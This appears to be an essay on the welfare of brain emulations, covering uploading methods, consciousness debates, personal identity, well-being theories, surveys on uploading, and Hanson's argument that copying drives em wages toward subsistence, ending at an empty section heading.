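# Would emulated minds make life better or worse? Hopeful and bleak accounts of a society of brain emulations

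## What a brain emulation is, and what a verdict on its life depends on

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson shortened the name to "em". Nobody has made a human em, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about them for decades, because a program that thinks like a person could also hold a job, and anyone with another computer could run a copy. Some writers expect ems to live longer and freer lives than biology could support, and in far greater numbers. Others expect ems to spend their lives in drudgery, to be owned by strangers, or to run a thriving economy in which nobody feels anything.

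Part of that disagreement concerns wages and law, but much of it comes from more basic questions: whether an em has experiences, whether it is the person who was scanned, and what would make its life good.

### From a brain to a running program

Scanning a brain and starting an emulation from the scan is usually called uploading. The outline has changed little since *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap drawn up after a workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. Researchers first record a living brain with electrodes or fluorescent indicators, to learn how its neurons fire and respond to one another. They then map its wiring, which present methods allow only after death. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections under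 an electron microscope, and use software to trace which neuron connects to which. Last, they write a program that gives every neuron and synapse a rule of behaviour, tune the rules until the model matches the recordings, and connect the model to a real or virtual body.

An emulation has to reproduce both a brain's behaviour and the process that produces it. Sandberg and Bostrom define this formally. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f determines the next state from the current state and some input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g determines outward behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system simulates the brain if it produces the same behaviour from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too hard to meet, because brains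 probably contain chaotic dynamics and any tiny error would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's ordinary noise, so that the emulation does what the person might well have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model will probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none. Researchers do not yet know how much biological detail an emulation would need to do this.

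Engineers would not need to understand the brain as a whole to build an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom say they would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next, and that they could have both without learning how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. So engineers could not tell whether an em felt anything just from the fact that it worked.

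Once the brain is software, its state at any instant can be saved as a file, which allows four things that a body does not. The most important for this report is copying. Anyone with the file can load it on a second machine and start a second em, which has the same memories up to that moment and its own experiences afterwards. The file also serves as a backup, so an em whose hardware burns down can resume from last night's save and lose a day. An em's speed can change too, because faster hardware runs more steps of the program per second. At sixty times human speed, an em would live through an hour in each minute of clock time and a year in about six days. Its surroundings can also be chosen, since its eyes and ears are input channels that can receive signals from a camera or a virtual garden.

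These features could harm an em as well as help it, though early enthusiasts often listed them as benefits. A saved copy that could be used to restore an em after a fire would also let an employer start that em from the same Monday morning as many times as there is work to do.

### Does an em feel anything?

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks an upload without consciousness would have at best a life "of greatly diminished meaning and value". He distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that nothing nonbiological can be conscious, from functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so that silicon organised in the right way would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how even neurons produce experience,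 and he knows of no principled difference between neurons and silicon that would allow only neurons to produce it. His main argument is a thought experiment about replacing a brain a little at a time.

1. Assume that engineers can build, for each neuron, an electronic part that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. (If some of what neurons do is not computable, the argument never gets started.)
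2. Swap the neurons for these parts one by one. Each part does what its neuron did, so the person goes on behaving exactly as before, and goes on claiming to be conscious.
3. The person's experience must then vanish suddenly at some swap, fade over many swaps, or last throughout.
4. Suppose it vanishes suddenly. Take the swap that did it and carry it out in ten or more smaller swaps. Either experience fades across those, or it vanishes at one of them, and one can divide again. Eventually a single neuron, or a fragment of one, has to make the difference between a full mental life and none, which seems extremely unlikely.
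5. Suppose it fades. Somewhere along the way there is a person who sees only in black and white, say, yet names every colour correctly and swears that nothing has changed. That person is conscious and also wildly wrong about their own consciousness, with no fault in their functioning to explain the error. Chalmers finds this implausible too.
6. What remains is that experience lasts throughout, including at the end, when no neurons are left.

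He concludes that any system with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. On his view, a simulation that preserves a brain's organisation would be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

The argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5, and both appeal to what is hard to believe. Chalmers grants that the procedure could, logically, turn everyone into zombies, philosophers' word for beings that behave like us but feel nothing. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, regards the fading qualia argument as the strongest one for the view that consciousness does not depend on material, but argues that it can be resisted. He asks whether it is plausible that any system with the right organisation would be conscious, even one made of beer cans and string, or a large crowd of people with walkie-talkies.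 Someone who doubts that the crowd would be conscious is also relying on what is hard to believe, so I don't think intuition alone favours either side.

The most developed case against conscious ems comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, identify consciousness with a physical system's power over its own past and future states. Φ ("phi") measures how much of that power belongs to the system as a whole, based on how much changes when the system is cut at its weakest link. Densely interconnected tissue such as the cerebral cortex has a high Φ, while a system made of nearly independent parts has a low one. A system has an experience of its own only if its Φ is higher than that of any system overlapping it.

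This calculation uses the computer's transistors, not the program it runs, and each transistor interacts directly with only a few others. Tononi and Koch therefore suspect that a computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would break up into a great many tiny systems, each with very low Φ. They compare the simulation to that of a star, which does not bend space around the computer. Both camps accept that some properties survive simulation and others do not, but they disagree about whether consciousness is one that does.

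*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, one system, a basic stored-program computer, simulates the other with full functional equivalence. By the theory's measures, the two do not have equivalent experience, regardless of what the simulated system does. Applying this result to a whole brain is an extrapolation, which the paper qualifies with "possibly".

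Even if this theory is right, ems might still feel, provided they ran on purpose-built machines with brain-like wiring instead of on ordinary computers. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies the theory to a silicon brain whose physical causal structure closely resembles that of a natural one, and counts it as conscious in the same sense as a human being.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts an exchange in which Chalmers challenges the theory on its own terms. Applying the theory means searching every subsystem and every level of description for the highest Φ, so he asks why a conventional computer would not have some. It may, but a little experience in a cluster of transistors would not be the em's own grief or delight, and so would give little support to the hope that ems have lives.

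A more damaging objection, to my mind the best on offer, goes back to the gradual swap.

 

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, points out that defenders of the theory must accept the fading that Chalmers found so implausible. He imagines the procedure carried out in secret on Tononi himself. "Twin Tononi", now wholly digital, still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. When he is shown a scan of his own head, he can disbelieve the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the theory. Shanahan expects him to give up the theory. In another version, experimenters offer the real Tononi $10,000 to be tortured for a while in digital form, with all memory of it wiped before they restore his neurons. If digital brains feel nothing, accepting would do him no harm, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept.

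People who refuse the money may only be unsure of the theory, which is sensible when the downside is torture. Shanahan's other point is stronger. Tononi's certainty that he is conscious does not come from measuring his Φ, and his digital twin becomes equally certain through a matching chain of causes, so it is hard to see why one would be justified and not the other. Shanahan concedes that functionalism has much the same problem, because people can't introspect on their functional organisation either.

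The dispute has not narrowed since. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, quoted at length in Science and Culture Today's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?* (2026), Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi call consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least on today's digital silicon hardware. One of their reasons, that intelligence differs from consciousness, has less force against ems than against AI, because ems would copy the brain's organisation as well as its performance. Their denial that brains are merely computers made of meat applies to ems directly. Opinion on machine consciousness in general is just as divided. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports that Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent in 2023, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton declared in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious.

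Every forecast of em welfare, hopeful or bleak, therefore depends on whether ems can feel anything. If they can't, no em enjoys the virtual garden or suffers in the sweatshop.

### Is the em the same person?

Someone deciding whether to be scanned has the further worry that the em may be conscious, cheerful and convinced that it is Dave, even though Dave is dead.

Chalmers gives an argument on each side of whether a person survives uploading. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, so that BioDave and DigiDave both exist. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, it is odd to think that destroying the brain would make him Dave. On the other side, suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with electronics each month for a hundred months. Dave seems to survive each replacement, so the wholly electronic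 Dave at the end is still Dave. If the process is sped up to take days, minutes or seconds, it approaches an instant upload, and there is no obvious speed at which Dave stops surviving.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one of them fails. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person would survive it, but he would hesitate before trying it. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a related case, a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. Of the philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards death. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the middle position that a person can survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, doubts that copying a person's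 mental states to a computer could move the person into it, whatever persons are.

Judging em society mostly doesn't require knowing whether an emulation is the same person as the original. If DigiDave is conscious, his days go well or badly for him whether he is Dave or a new person with Dave's memories. An observer asking how a billion ems fare can treat each one as a person and look at how that person lives. The question does matter when judging how ems are created, because if destructive scanning kills people, it ends one human life per person scanned, however many copies follow. It also matters whenever someone shuts down one copy while another continues from the same saved state, because people disagree over whether that is a death or something closer to forgetting an afternoon.

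### What would make an em's life good

Even if we assume that ems can feel, the standard theories of well-being can give different answers about what the same em needs to live well.

Suppose an em accountant spends nearly all her waking time matching invoices to payments. She would admit that the work is dull, but she enjoys it and feels a small satisfaction each time a column balances. Before her scan, she wanted to raise children and write a history of her home town. She still wants to do both, but her work leaves her no time for either.

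Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure minus pain, and by that measure the accountant is doing well. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. They would judge her life less favorably, because the two things she wants most are out of reach. A third group holds that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Their lists usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and the accountant has little of any of these.

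Suppose that someone edits her, or picks a different person to copy, so that the accountant no longer wants children or the book. She has as much pleasure as before, and the desire theorist no longer has a complaint, unless the theory discounts desires that someone else has installed, as some versions do. By the objective list theory, her life still goes as poorly as it did. For biological people this kind of case is a thought experiment, but an em's employer might be able to arrange it.

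The philosopher Susan Wolf adds meaning as a consideration separate from both happiness and morality. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a life has meaning when a person loves things worthy of love and engages with them in a positive way. Both conditions are necessary. She discusses a version of the Sisyphus myth in which the gods condemn him to roll a stone uphill for ever but also make him love doing it. He is happier than the original Sisyphus, but Wolf denies that his life has become meaningful, because rolling the stone is no more worthwhile. Whether the accountant's work is meaningful therefore depends on details that hedonists can ignore. If her invoices keep a hospital supplied with medicine and she cares about that, her work may well qualify. It does not qualify, however good it makes her feel, if two companies' programs generate the invoices to test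 each other's filing.

The verdict also depends on the standard a life has to meet. One standard is that the life is worth living, meaning that it is better for the person who lives it than no life at all. This is a low standard, which the accountant's life meets easily if hedonism is right and less surely if welfare depends on a demanding list of goods. It matters so much in this debate because of the total view, which holds that a population is better the greater its total welfare. Lives worth living add to that total and lives worse than nothing subtract from it, so enough accountants will outweigh any smaller population of people with richer lives. Someone who rejects the total view can agree that every em has a life worth living and still think the world was better before ems existed.

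### Five assumptions

Any account of em society takes something for granted on each of five points, often without mentioning it.

1. Whether ems feel. An author who assumes that they do has sided with Chalmers, or is counting on suitable hardware.
2. Whose brains people scan, and which of the resulting ems they go on to copy. A million copies of one contented accountant would make a very different society from a million strangers, and whoever pays for the copying will have views about temperament.
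3. What ems earn above their running costs, which are hardware, energy, cooling and upkeep. An em with a surplus can buy time off. An em without one has to work in order to keep running.
4. Who controls them: who holds the saved files, sets the speed, chooses the surroundings and can switch the machine off. It might be the em, an employer, a government or a thief.
5. What makes a life good, whether pleasure, satisfied desire, a list of goods or Wolf's kind of meaning, and whether a larger number of such lives is better.

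## From the 1970s on: Would uploading make a single life richer or poorer?

Before economists asked what ems would earn, other writers argued about whether a single em's life would be better than the biological life it followed, if the scan worked, the em was conscious and nobody exploited it.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, believed that uploading loses nothing important, because he took a person to be a pattern of activity that can run on neurons or on something else. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagines a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with software one thin layer at a time, in a gradual swap much like Chalmers's. The patient stays awake and can press a button to compare each layer with its program before the surgeon removes the tissue. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes in a new body of the kind he ordered. He can then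 turn up a dial to think a thousand times faster.

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, drew up a longer list of benefits. Nick Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) says that uploads wouldn't age, would be easier to enhance, and could restart from a backup after an accident, live cheaply without food or housing, and travel as data at the speed of light. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom argues that it could be very good for a person to have health, intellect or emotional range far beyond the human maximum.

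How good these things are depends on the theory of welfare. Freedom from illness matters directly to a hedonist because illness hurts, and it matters on the other theories because sick people can do less of what they want or ought to value. The value of extra time depends on what fills it, so a thousand more years could be very good or very bad. A backup is worth as much as the life it saves, but it benefits the em only if the restarted em would be the same person. A desire theorist would count a new body or an extra sense as good if the em wanted it, and a hedonist would if the em enjoyed it.

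The theories disagree most about wider capacities. Suppose an em triples her memory and can now follow proofs that no human could hold in mind. On an objective list theory that counts knowledge as a good, she is better off for that alone. For a hedonist, it depends on whether she enjoys the proofs. Desire theories face a puzzle, because the em could hardly have wanted to understand things she couldn't conceive of. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom borrows the philosopher David Lewis's answer that something is valuable for her if she would want to want it, were she fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly.

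Moravec did not expect his patient to stay the same for long. He warns in *Mind Children* that survivors will have to continually discard parts of themselves to keep up with new conditions and competitors. In time, outside pressure will shape them more than their own wishes do, and their old interests will end up in an archive. For example, an accountant who uploaded to write the history of her home town would have centuries to work on it but would no longer be interested in the town.

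### Whether a long life must go stale

Bernard Williams had described this trap fifteen years earlier, in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). His example is the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir that has kept her at age forty-two for three hundred years. Nothing moves her any more, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thinks that anyone would end up like her. He argues that categorical desires give people reason to go on living. Wanting to raise a child, for example, gives someone a reason to stay alive, whereas wanting lunch matters only if they are going to be alive anyway. An endless life would have to sustain categorical desires. If EM's character stays fixed, everything that could interest a person like her will eventually have happened, and she will be bored. If her character keeps changing, new things can interest her, but the person who enjoys them will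 no longer care about what EM wanted to live for, so EM has little reason to look forward to that life as her own.

Uploading could bring the problem on fast. At Moravec's thousandfold speed, an em would get through EM's 342 years in about four months.

John Martin Fischer replied, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), that Williams had neglected pleasures that people can enjoy repeatedly. A woman who climbs a mountain to prove that she can master her fear of heights has no reason to climb it again, but people go back to good meals, sex, music and prayer all their lives. Fischer sees no reason why these pleasures should stop satisfying if they are spaced out and mixed with others. He also thinks that Williams is too strict about character. People of twenty expect to care about different things at sixty, and they don't see this as a reason to die before then, provided that the changes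 come through experience and reflection.

Williams needed to show that boredom is inevitable, and Fischer seems right that it isn't. But nobody knows whether anyone's taste for string quartets would last ten thousand years. Repeatable pleasures also matter more to a hedonist than to someone who thinks a good life needs achievement, since proving a theorem for the second time is not much of an achievement.

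An em that controls its own off switch can live for as long as life is good and then stop, or pause for a century and see what has changed. So even if Williams is right, he has shown only that uploading benefits such an em for a limited time, and that time may be long. An em that can't switch itself off might have to go on living after its life has stopped being good.

### Whether virtual goods are hollow

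In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that gives people any experience they like. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her experiences for the next two.

Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do things, and the machine only makes us feel as if we had done them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank has hardly any character. The machine also confines us to a world that people have made, with nothing deeper to discover. He was arguing against hedonism, but an em in a virtual garden seems uncomfortably similar to the woman in the tank.

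Chalmers takes up the comparison in *Reality+* (2022). He thinks the tank's experiences put people off partly because they are illusory and scripted, and a virtual world doesn't have to be either. Its inhabitants can know where they are, make choices that nobody planned, and meet other real people. He also holds that virtual objects are real things, made of data and able to affect one another, and that a friendship formed in a virtual café is a real friendship. He worries less about living in an artificial world, since people in cities already do.

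This reply works better for some goods than for others. Friendship, mathematics and music can all survive the move to a virtual world, because none of them depends on physical surroundings. Rescuing a virtual child from a virtual river achieves nothing unless the child is conscious. If the em doesn't know whether the child is, her position is much like that of someone in Nozick's tank. But an em need not live in a virtual world. She could operate a robot body, or work as an accountant and handle invoices from the same hospital as a human accountant.

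People's dislike of the tank is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that 77 per cent of the philosophers they surveyed would refuse to enter and 13 per cent would accept. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and were now offered the chance to disconnect. When he told them nothing about the life outside, nearly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to give up a familiar life, and for a copy that had spent years in a virtual town, the familiar life would be the one there.

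### What a body contributes

Katherine Hayles opens *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her horror at Moravec's robot surgeon. She doubts that a mind could leave its body and arrive unchanged, and hopes for a future in which people use information technology and still accept that they are finite. In *AI and the Afterlife* (2024), a report for the Christian think tank Theos, Mladin describes uploading as an attempt to live on as "a disembodied mind or consciousness". He judges the idea scientifically and philosophically incoherent because of what it assumes about mind, identity and body.

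Defenders of uploading can agree that a "disembodied" life would be dreadful if the word means having no body of any sort. Moravec wrote in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that people start to hallucinate after some hours in a sensory deprivation tank, and that a transplanted mind would need a consistent body, real or simulated, to stay sane. An em with simulated lungs and skin could get out of breath and enjoy a hot bath. If such experiences felt right, a hedonist would have no objection left.

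Samuel Scheffler's argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) is harder to answer by improving the simulation. He thinks human values were shaped by limited time, recognisable stages of life, and constant exposure to illness, injury and loss. Choosing a career matters partly because nobody has time for every career, and people can show courage only when they have something to fear. Without these conditions, it isn't clear that people would go on valuing the same things, or much at all.

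Scheffler is writing about immortality, though, and an em wouldn't be immortal in his sense. Somebody could delete it, or the firm that runs its hardware could go bankrupt. A backup would protect it from accidents such as drowning but leave it exposed to whoever holds the file. That isn't obviously an improvement, since an em might have less control over who holds its file than a swimmer has over where she swims.

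An em would more plainly risk losing the shared timetable of human life, in which friends grow up and grow old together. If an em ran at sixty times human speed while her sister took a two-week holiday, the separation would last more than two years for the em. Anyone who thinks friendship is good in itself has to count this as a drawback of speed, although the em could avoid it by slowing down.

### Whether a copy can be irreplaceable

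Williams also worried about copying before there was much talk of uploads. In *Are Persons Bodies?* (1970) he imagined a world with many near-identical copies of a woman called Mary Smith. A man who loved Mary might find that he loved the type, so any copy would do. Williams doubted that this would be much like loving a person.

Derek Parfit disagreed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought that if a single replica took Mary's place and remembered her life with the man, his love could reasonably carry over to the replica without becoming love of a type. Several copies running at once are a harder case, but they would not stay interchangeable for long, because within a year only one of them would have been at his bedside through an illness.

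In the novel *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), having a spare copy does nothing to soften a loss. An em called Peer copies himself so that one version can follow Kate, the em he loves, into a hidden virtual city. He expects her to leave a copy of herself behind too, but she doesn't. The Peer who stays knows that he is also with her, and grieves anyway. His grief makes sense because he doesn't experience the other Peer's happiness, though a novel can't prove how people would feel.

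An employer might well treat ems as interchangeable, which could make their lives much worse. But that wouldn't mean any of those lives mattered less to the em living it.

### Peer and the table legs

The Peer who stayed behind cures his grief by editing himself. He climbs down an endless skyscraper, having programmed his moods and memories to repeat in a loop of about fifteen subjective minutes. He has never felt so peaceful. He can't remember whether he set the loop to end, and he decides that it doesn't matter, because living through one cycle is the same as living through a thousand. If he is right, running an em for longer doesn't always give it more life, which is a problem for anyone who counts extra time among the benefits of uploading.

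The Peer who went with Kate has made a less drastic change. He has an "exoself", a program that adjusts his mind from outside, and every few decades it gives him a new passion at random. He once spent sixty-seven years studying the human brain. Later he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and then contributed new results to group theory. Now he makes table legs. He has finished 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He has protected a few attachments from these changes, including his interest in Kate, though they haven't met for almost ten years.

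Kate is appalled. She accepts that someone who lives for ever might need artificial interests, but she wants him to choose them more carefully, or to let himself get bored and move on. Peer answers that her way of living is just as artificial, because she could edit away her dissatisfaction too, so her decades of aimless depression are also a choice. He adds that if he kept to worthy pursuits, he would soon repeat himself.

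His second answer is poor, because moments later he insists there is always a new art form or field of study to invent. If so, he could stick to worthwhile ones and never run out. His first answer is better. Once an em can remove boredom, keeping it is a choice, and someone who keeps it should be able to say what purpose it serves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tries to do so in two essays. *Complex Novelty* (2008) opens with Peer's table legs. Yudkowsky found Peer's future so bleak that he wasn't sure he could bring himself to pursue it, even if it were the best available. He could perhaps imagine carving one leg, if there was something to learn from it. *In Praise of Boredom* proposes that a mind should never tire of its most basic values, such as caring about other sentient minds, or of low-level routines such as breathing, but should look for novelty in between.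 By that rule, Peer is right to protect his interest in Kate but should have stopped carving table legs long ago.

Readers who commented on *Complex Novelty* raised two good objections. One pointed out that Peer hasn't run out of harder things to do, since his exoself picks his tasks at random and the legs happened to come after the mathematics. Another knew a mathematics professor who had made a great many bows as a hobby and still enjoyed it. Repetitive craft can be part of a good life, but the professor took up bows because something about them appealed to him, and he can stop when it no longer does, whereas Peer would have been just as happy with any other task.

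Williams anticipated this. He thought boredom is often a response to surroundings that really do have little left to offer, and that a person who is never bored may simply not be paying attention. Peer can't judge from his pleasure whether what he is doing is worth doing. A hedonist would still rank his life among the best imaginable. But if meaning requires loving things that deserve it, as Wolf argues, then his decades on the brain probably had some meaning and his decades at the lathe have very little, even though he feels equally fulfilled in both.

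Editing alone doesn't cause this. An em who switched off her boredom for a month to finish her book's index would be doing so for a project she already cared about. Peer has given up such projects too, and lets a random process choose new ones.

### What people say they would want

Surveys can show how widely people share these hopes and fears, but not how an em's life would go, because both people who like the idea of uploading and people who hate it may be wrong about it.

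In the larger of two recent studies, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked about morality. They recruited 1,040 people online and kept 1,007 after excluding some who failed attention checks, answered suspiciously fast or were not native English speakers. Participants first answered questions about meaning in their own lives. They then read a story derived from Moravec's, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants judged his decision on nine items, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and later said what they thought happens after death.

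Average approval was 4.58 among the 298 people who believed death is the end, 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed in some kind of afterlife. People also approved less if they felt more strongly that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things. That correlation was weak (−0.19), accounting for less than 4 per cent of the variation in approval. Once the researchers controlled for this feeling, a sense of purpose and a belief that life is comprehensible did not help predict approval.

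Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who feel they matter may already expect to leave a legacy, and so have less use for a digital afterlife. They acknowledge that this is a guess. They did not register these analyses in advance, and a correlation can't show what causes what. Since the scientist's body dies in the story, some participants may have been condemning a suicide. Someone could also approve of his choice without wanting it for themselves.

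The other study, *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), did ask people what they wanted. Its website told the stories of two fictional uploads through clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. The 128 participants, recruited mainly online, spent an average of 71 minutes on it. If their bodies were dying, 38 per cent said they would upload, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in Thornton's 2020 survey. Thornton reads this as part of a rise in public favour, but with samples this small the difference could be chance. The clips may also have swayed people, and the study had no control group that could have revealed this.

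Many participants had arrived at the philosophers' worries by themselves. Forty-one per cent preferred an extra span of life, whose length they could choose, to living for ever, often because they expected immortality to be lonely or boring. Over a third chose immortality, and about a quarter wanted neither. One of these said, "There is a charm in becoming compost." Just over half wanted a physical body after uploading, although robot bodies put most people off. Life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. Only 28 per cent would accept surviving as a copy. The thought of no longer being strictly human troubled most participants, but a majority still expected an uploaded life to be worth living.

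Thornton and colleagues also asked participants to rank the three most attractive features of uploading, giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third. Being there for loved ones came first with 165 points, well ahead of greater happiness with 98. Participants ranked their worries in the same way, and mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points. An em's safety from that would depend on who controlled the file. Loss of meaning came second with 71 points, ahead of being only a copy with 66 and having no physical body with 36.

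## 1994: Hanson's argument that copying drives wages to subsistence

Over Christmas 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school, Robin Hanson asked what would happen once ems had to earn their keep and anyone with money could pay for another copy. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argues that wages would collapse, possibly to subsistence, but that almost everyone could still be better off. It assumes that emulation would arrive before artificial intelligence of human ability, so there would still be plenty of work for human minds.

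### The contract lawyer's copy

Hanson starts with an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and the painting on her wall, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy could practise law too, that would depend largely on whether its wages covered some minimum standard of living.

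If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its new hardware, repay the loan from its wages, and still be glad to exist. The original could be the lender.

Each copy can start work at once, so it adds a lawyer to the market and pushes pay down a little. Making another copy remains worthwhile until pay is close to the lowest wage that any capable em will accept. Hanson adds that there must be enough willing ems that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. By the end there are more lawyers, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of the new ones are copies of a single em.

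As an invented example, suppose that lawyers earn 100,000 a year. Hardware costs 4,000 a year per em, including loan repayments, and the least demanding em who can do the job wants another 1,000. Pay falls to 5,000, a twentieth of its old level. The number of lawyers that clients then hire depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, the number of lawyers is multiplied by 20^ε and the total wage bill by 20^ε ÷ 20.

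| Elasticity of demand | Number of lawyers | Total wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 4.5 times as many | falls by more than three-quarters |
| 1 | 20 times as many | unchanged |
| 2 | 400 times as many | 20 times larger |

Each lawyer earns 5,000 in every row. Demand determines only how many of them there are.

Hanson expected early ems to lack good bodies, which would protect janitors from competition for longer than programmers. He also thought that many near-identical copies might do badly at work that needs fresh ideas. But workers in a trade that no em knew would not be protected for long, because lenders would fund copies to learn it if it paid more than an em's minimum plus the cost of learning it.

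He later gave a fuller formula for the wage in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* It adds the cost of the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. With enough copies, training adds little to the wage. If it costs a million to train a lawyer, each of 100,000 copies has to recover only 10. In a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) also predicted "open source" ems, who would let anyone copy them and would do almost any job in return for their hardware costs. If one of them could practise contract law, pay in the example would fall to 4,000, and better lawyers could charge more only to the extent that they were better.

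### Why the ems' own standards would not stop the fall

Hanson considers two points at which wages might stop falling. One is a limit set by values, reached when almost no capable em thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. The other is subsistence, where any further cut in an em's standard of living would reduce her productivity so much that she couldn't afford even the lower standard.

Hanson accepts that wages would stop falling before they reached subsistence if people's values stayed the same, because few people who would make productive ems would work for a bare living. But copying makes the values of those who accept low wages more common. Suppose that engineers scan a thousand lawyers, of whom 999 would refuse to be copied for less than 50,000 a year and one would accept 5,000. If the elasticity of demand for lawyers is 2, there are soon 400,000 jobs at 5,000, all held by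 her copies. Almost every working lawyer is then willing to work for 5,000, although no individual lawyer has changed her mind.

Biological populations change in this way too, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families have averaged nine children for a century. People with such values might eventually predominate, but each generation takes decades, and the economy has been changing much faster. Copying an em requires no childhood and passes on values more reliably than upbringing does. Lenders would speed up the change by seeking out capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since their copies would be the most likely to repay.

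A person's tolerance for low pay could wear out after a few years, and Hanson allows that values drift with age. But investors can start again from a file saved before the lawyer's attitude changed.

Selection can favour an em who demands more pay if she also produces more, because the wages in Hanson's argument are per product, not per hour, as he points out in a footnote. An em who insists on 8,000 a year but drafts 200 contracts costs her clients 40 for each one. A rival who accepts 5,000 and drafts 100 costs them 50 for each, and loses the work. In the long run he expects selection to favour whatever values bring a clan of copies the greatest financial return. Clans that are reluctant to copy fall behind, and so do clans that copy for pleasure and end up with copies that earn less than they cost.

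For the same reason, Hanson expects ems to lose "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute proportionally to long-term productivity, but not to become as poor as possible. He expects them to keep leisure that increases their total output. Suppose an em drafts 300 contracts a year if she works every day, but 330 if she takes one day off a week, because she is fresher. Clans that take the free day will outcompete clans that don't. If a second free day would reduce her output to 310, it is a frill, even if she would enjoy it more than the first.

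Much of what people live for could fail this test. Hanson thinks the desire for children may be the hardest for selection to remove, but he expects new children would rarely be worth their cost when a clan can copy trained adults. The em accountant would probably have to give up both her hopes of a family and her book about her home town.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, takes the selection argument further. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity lets one line of ems outbid the rest for computers. Shulman argues that groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group would gain more than that, because they could experiment on themselves freely and replace a tired worker with a fresh copy. They could also agree to limit copying and so keep some profit, whereas other ems would drive their own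 wages down. Hanson doubted that so much devotion was necessary. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he replied that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits, since a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it starts. He conceded that this too would select somewhat for ems who accept such terms peacefully.

### Why total wealth would rise

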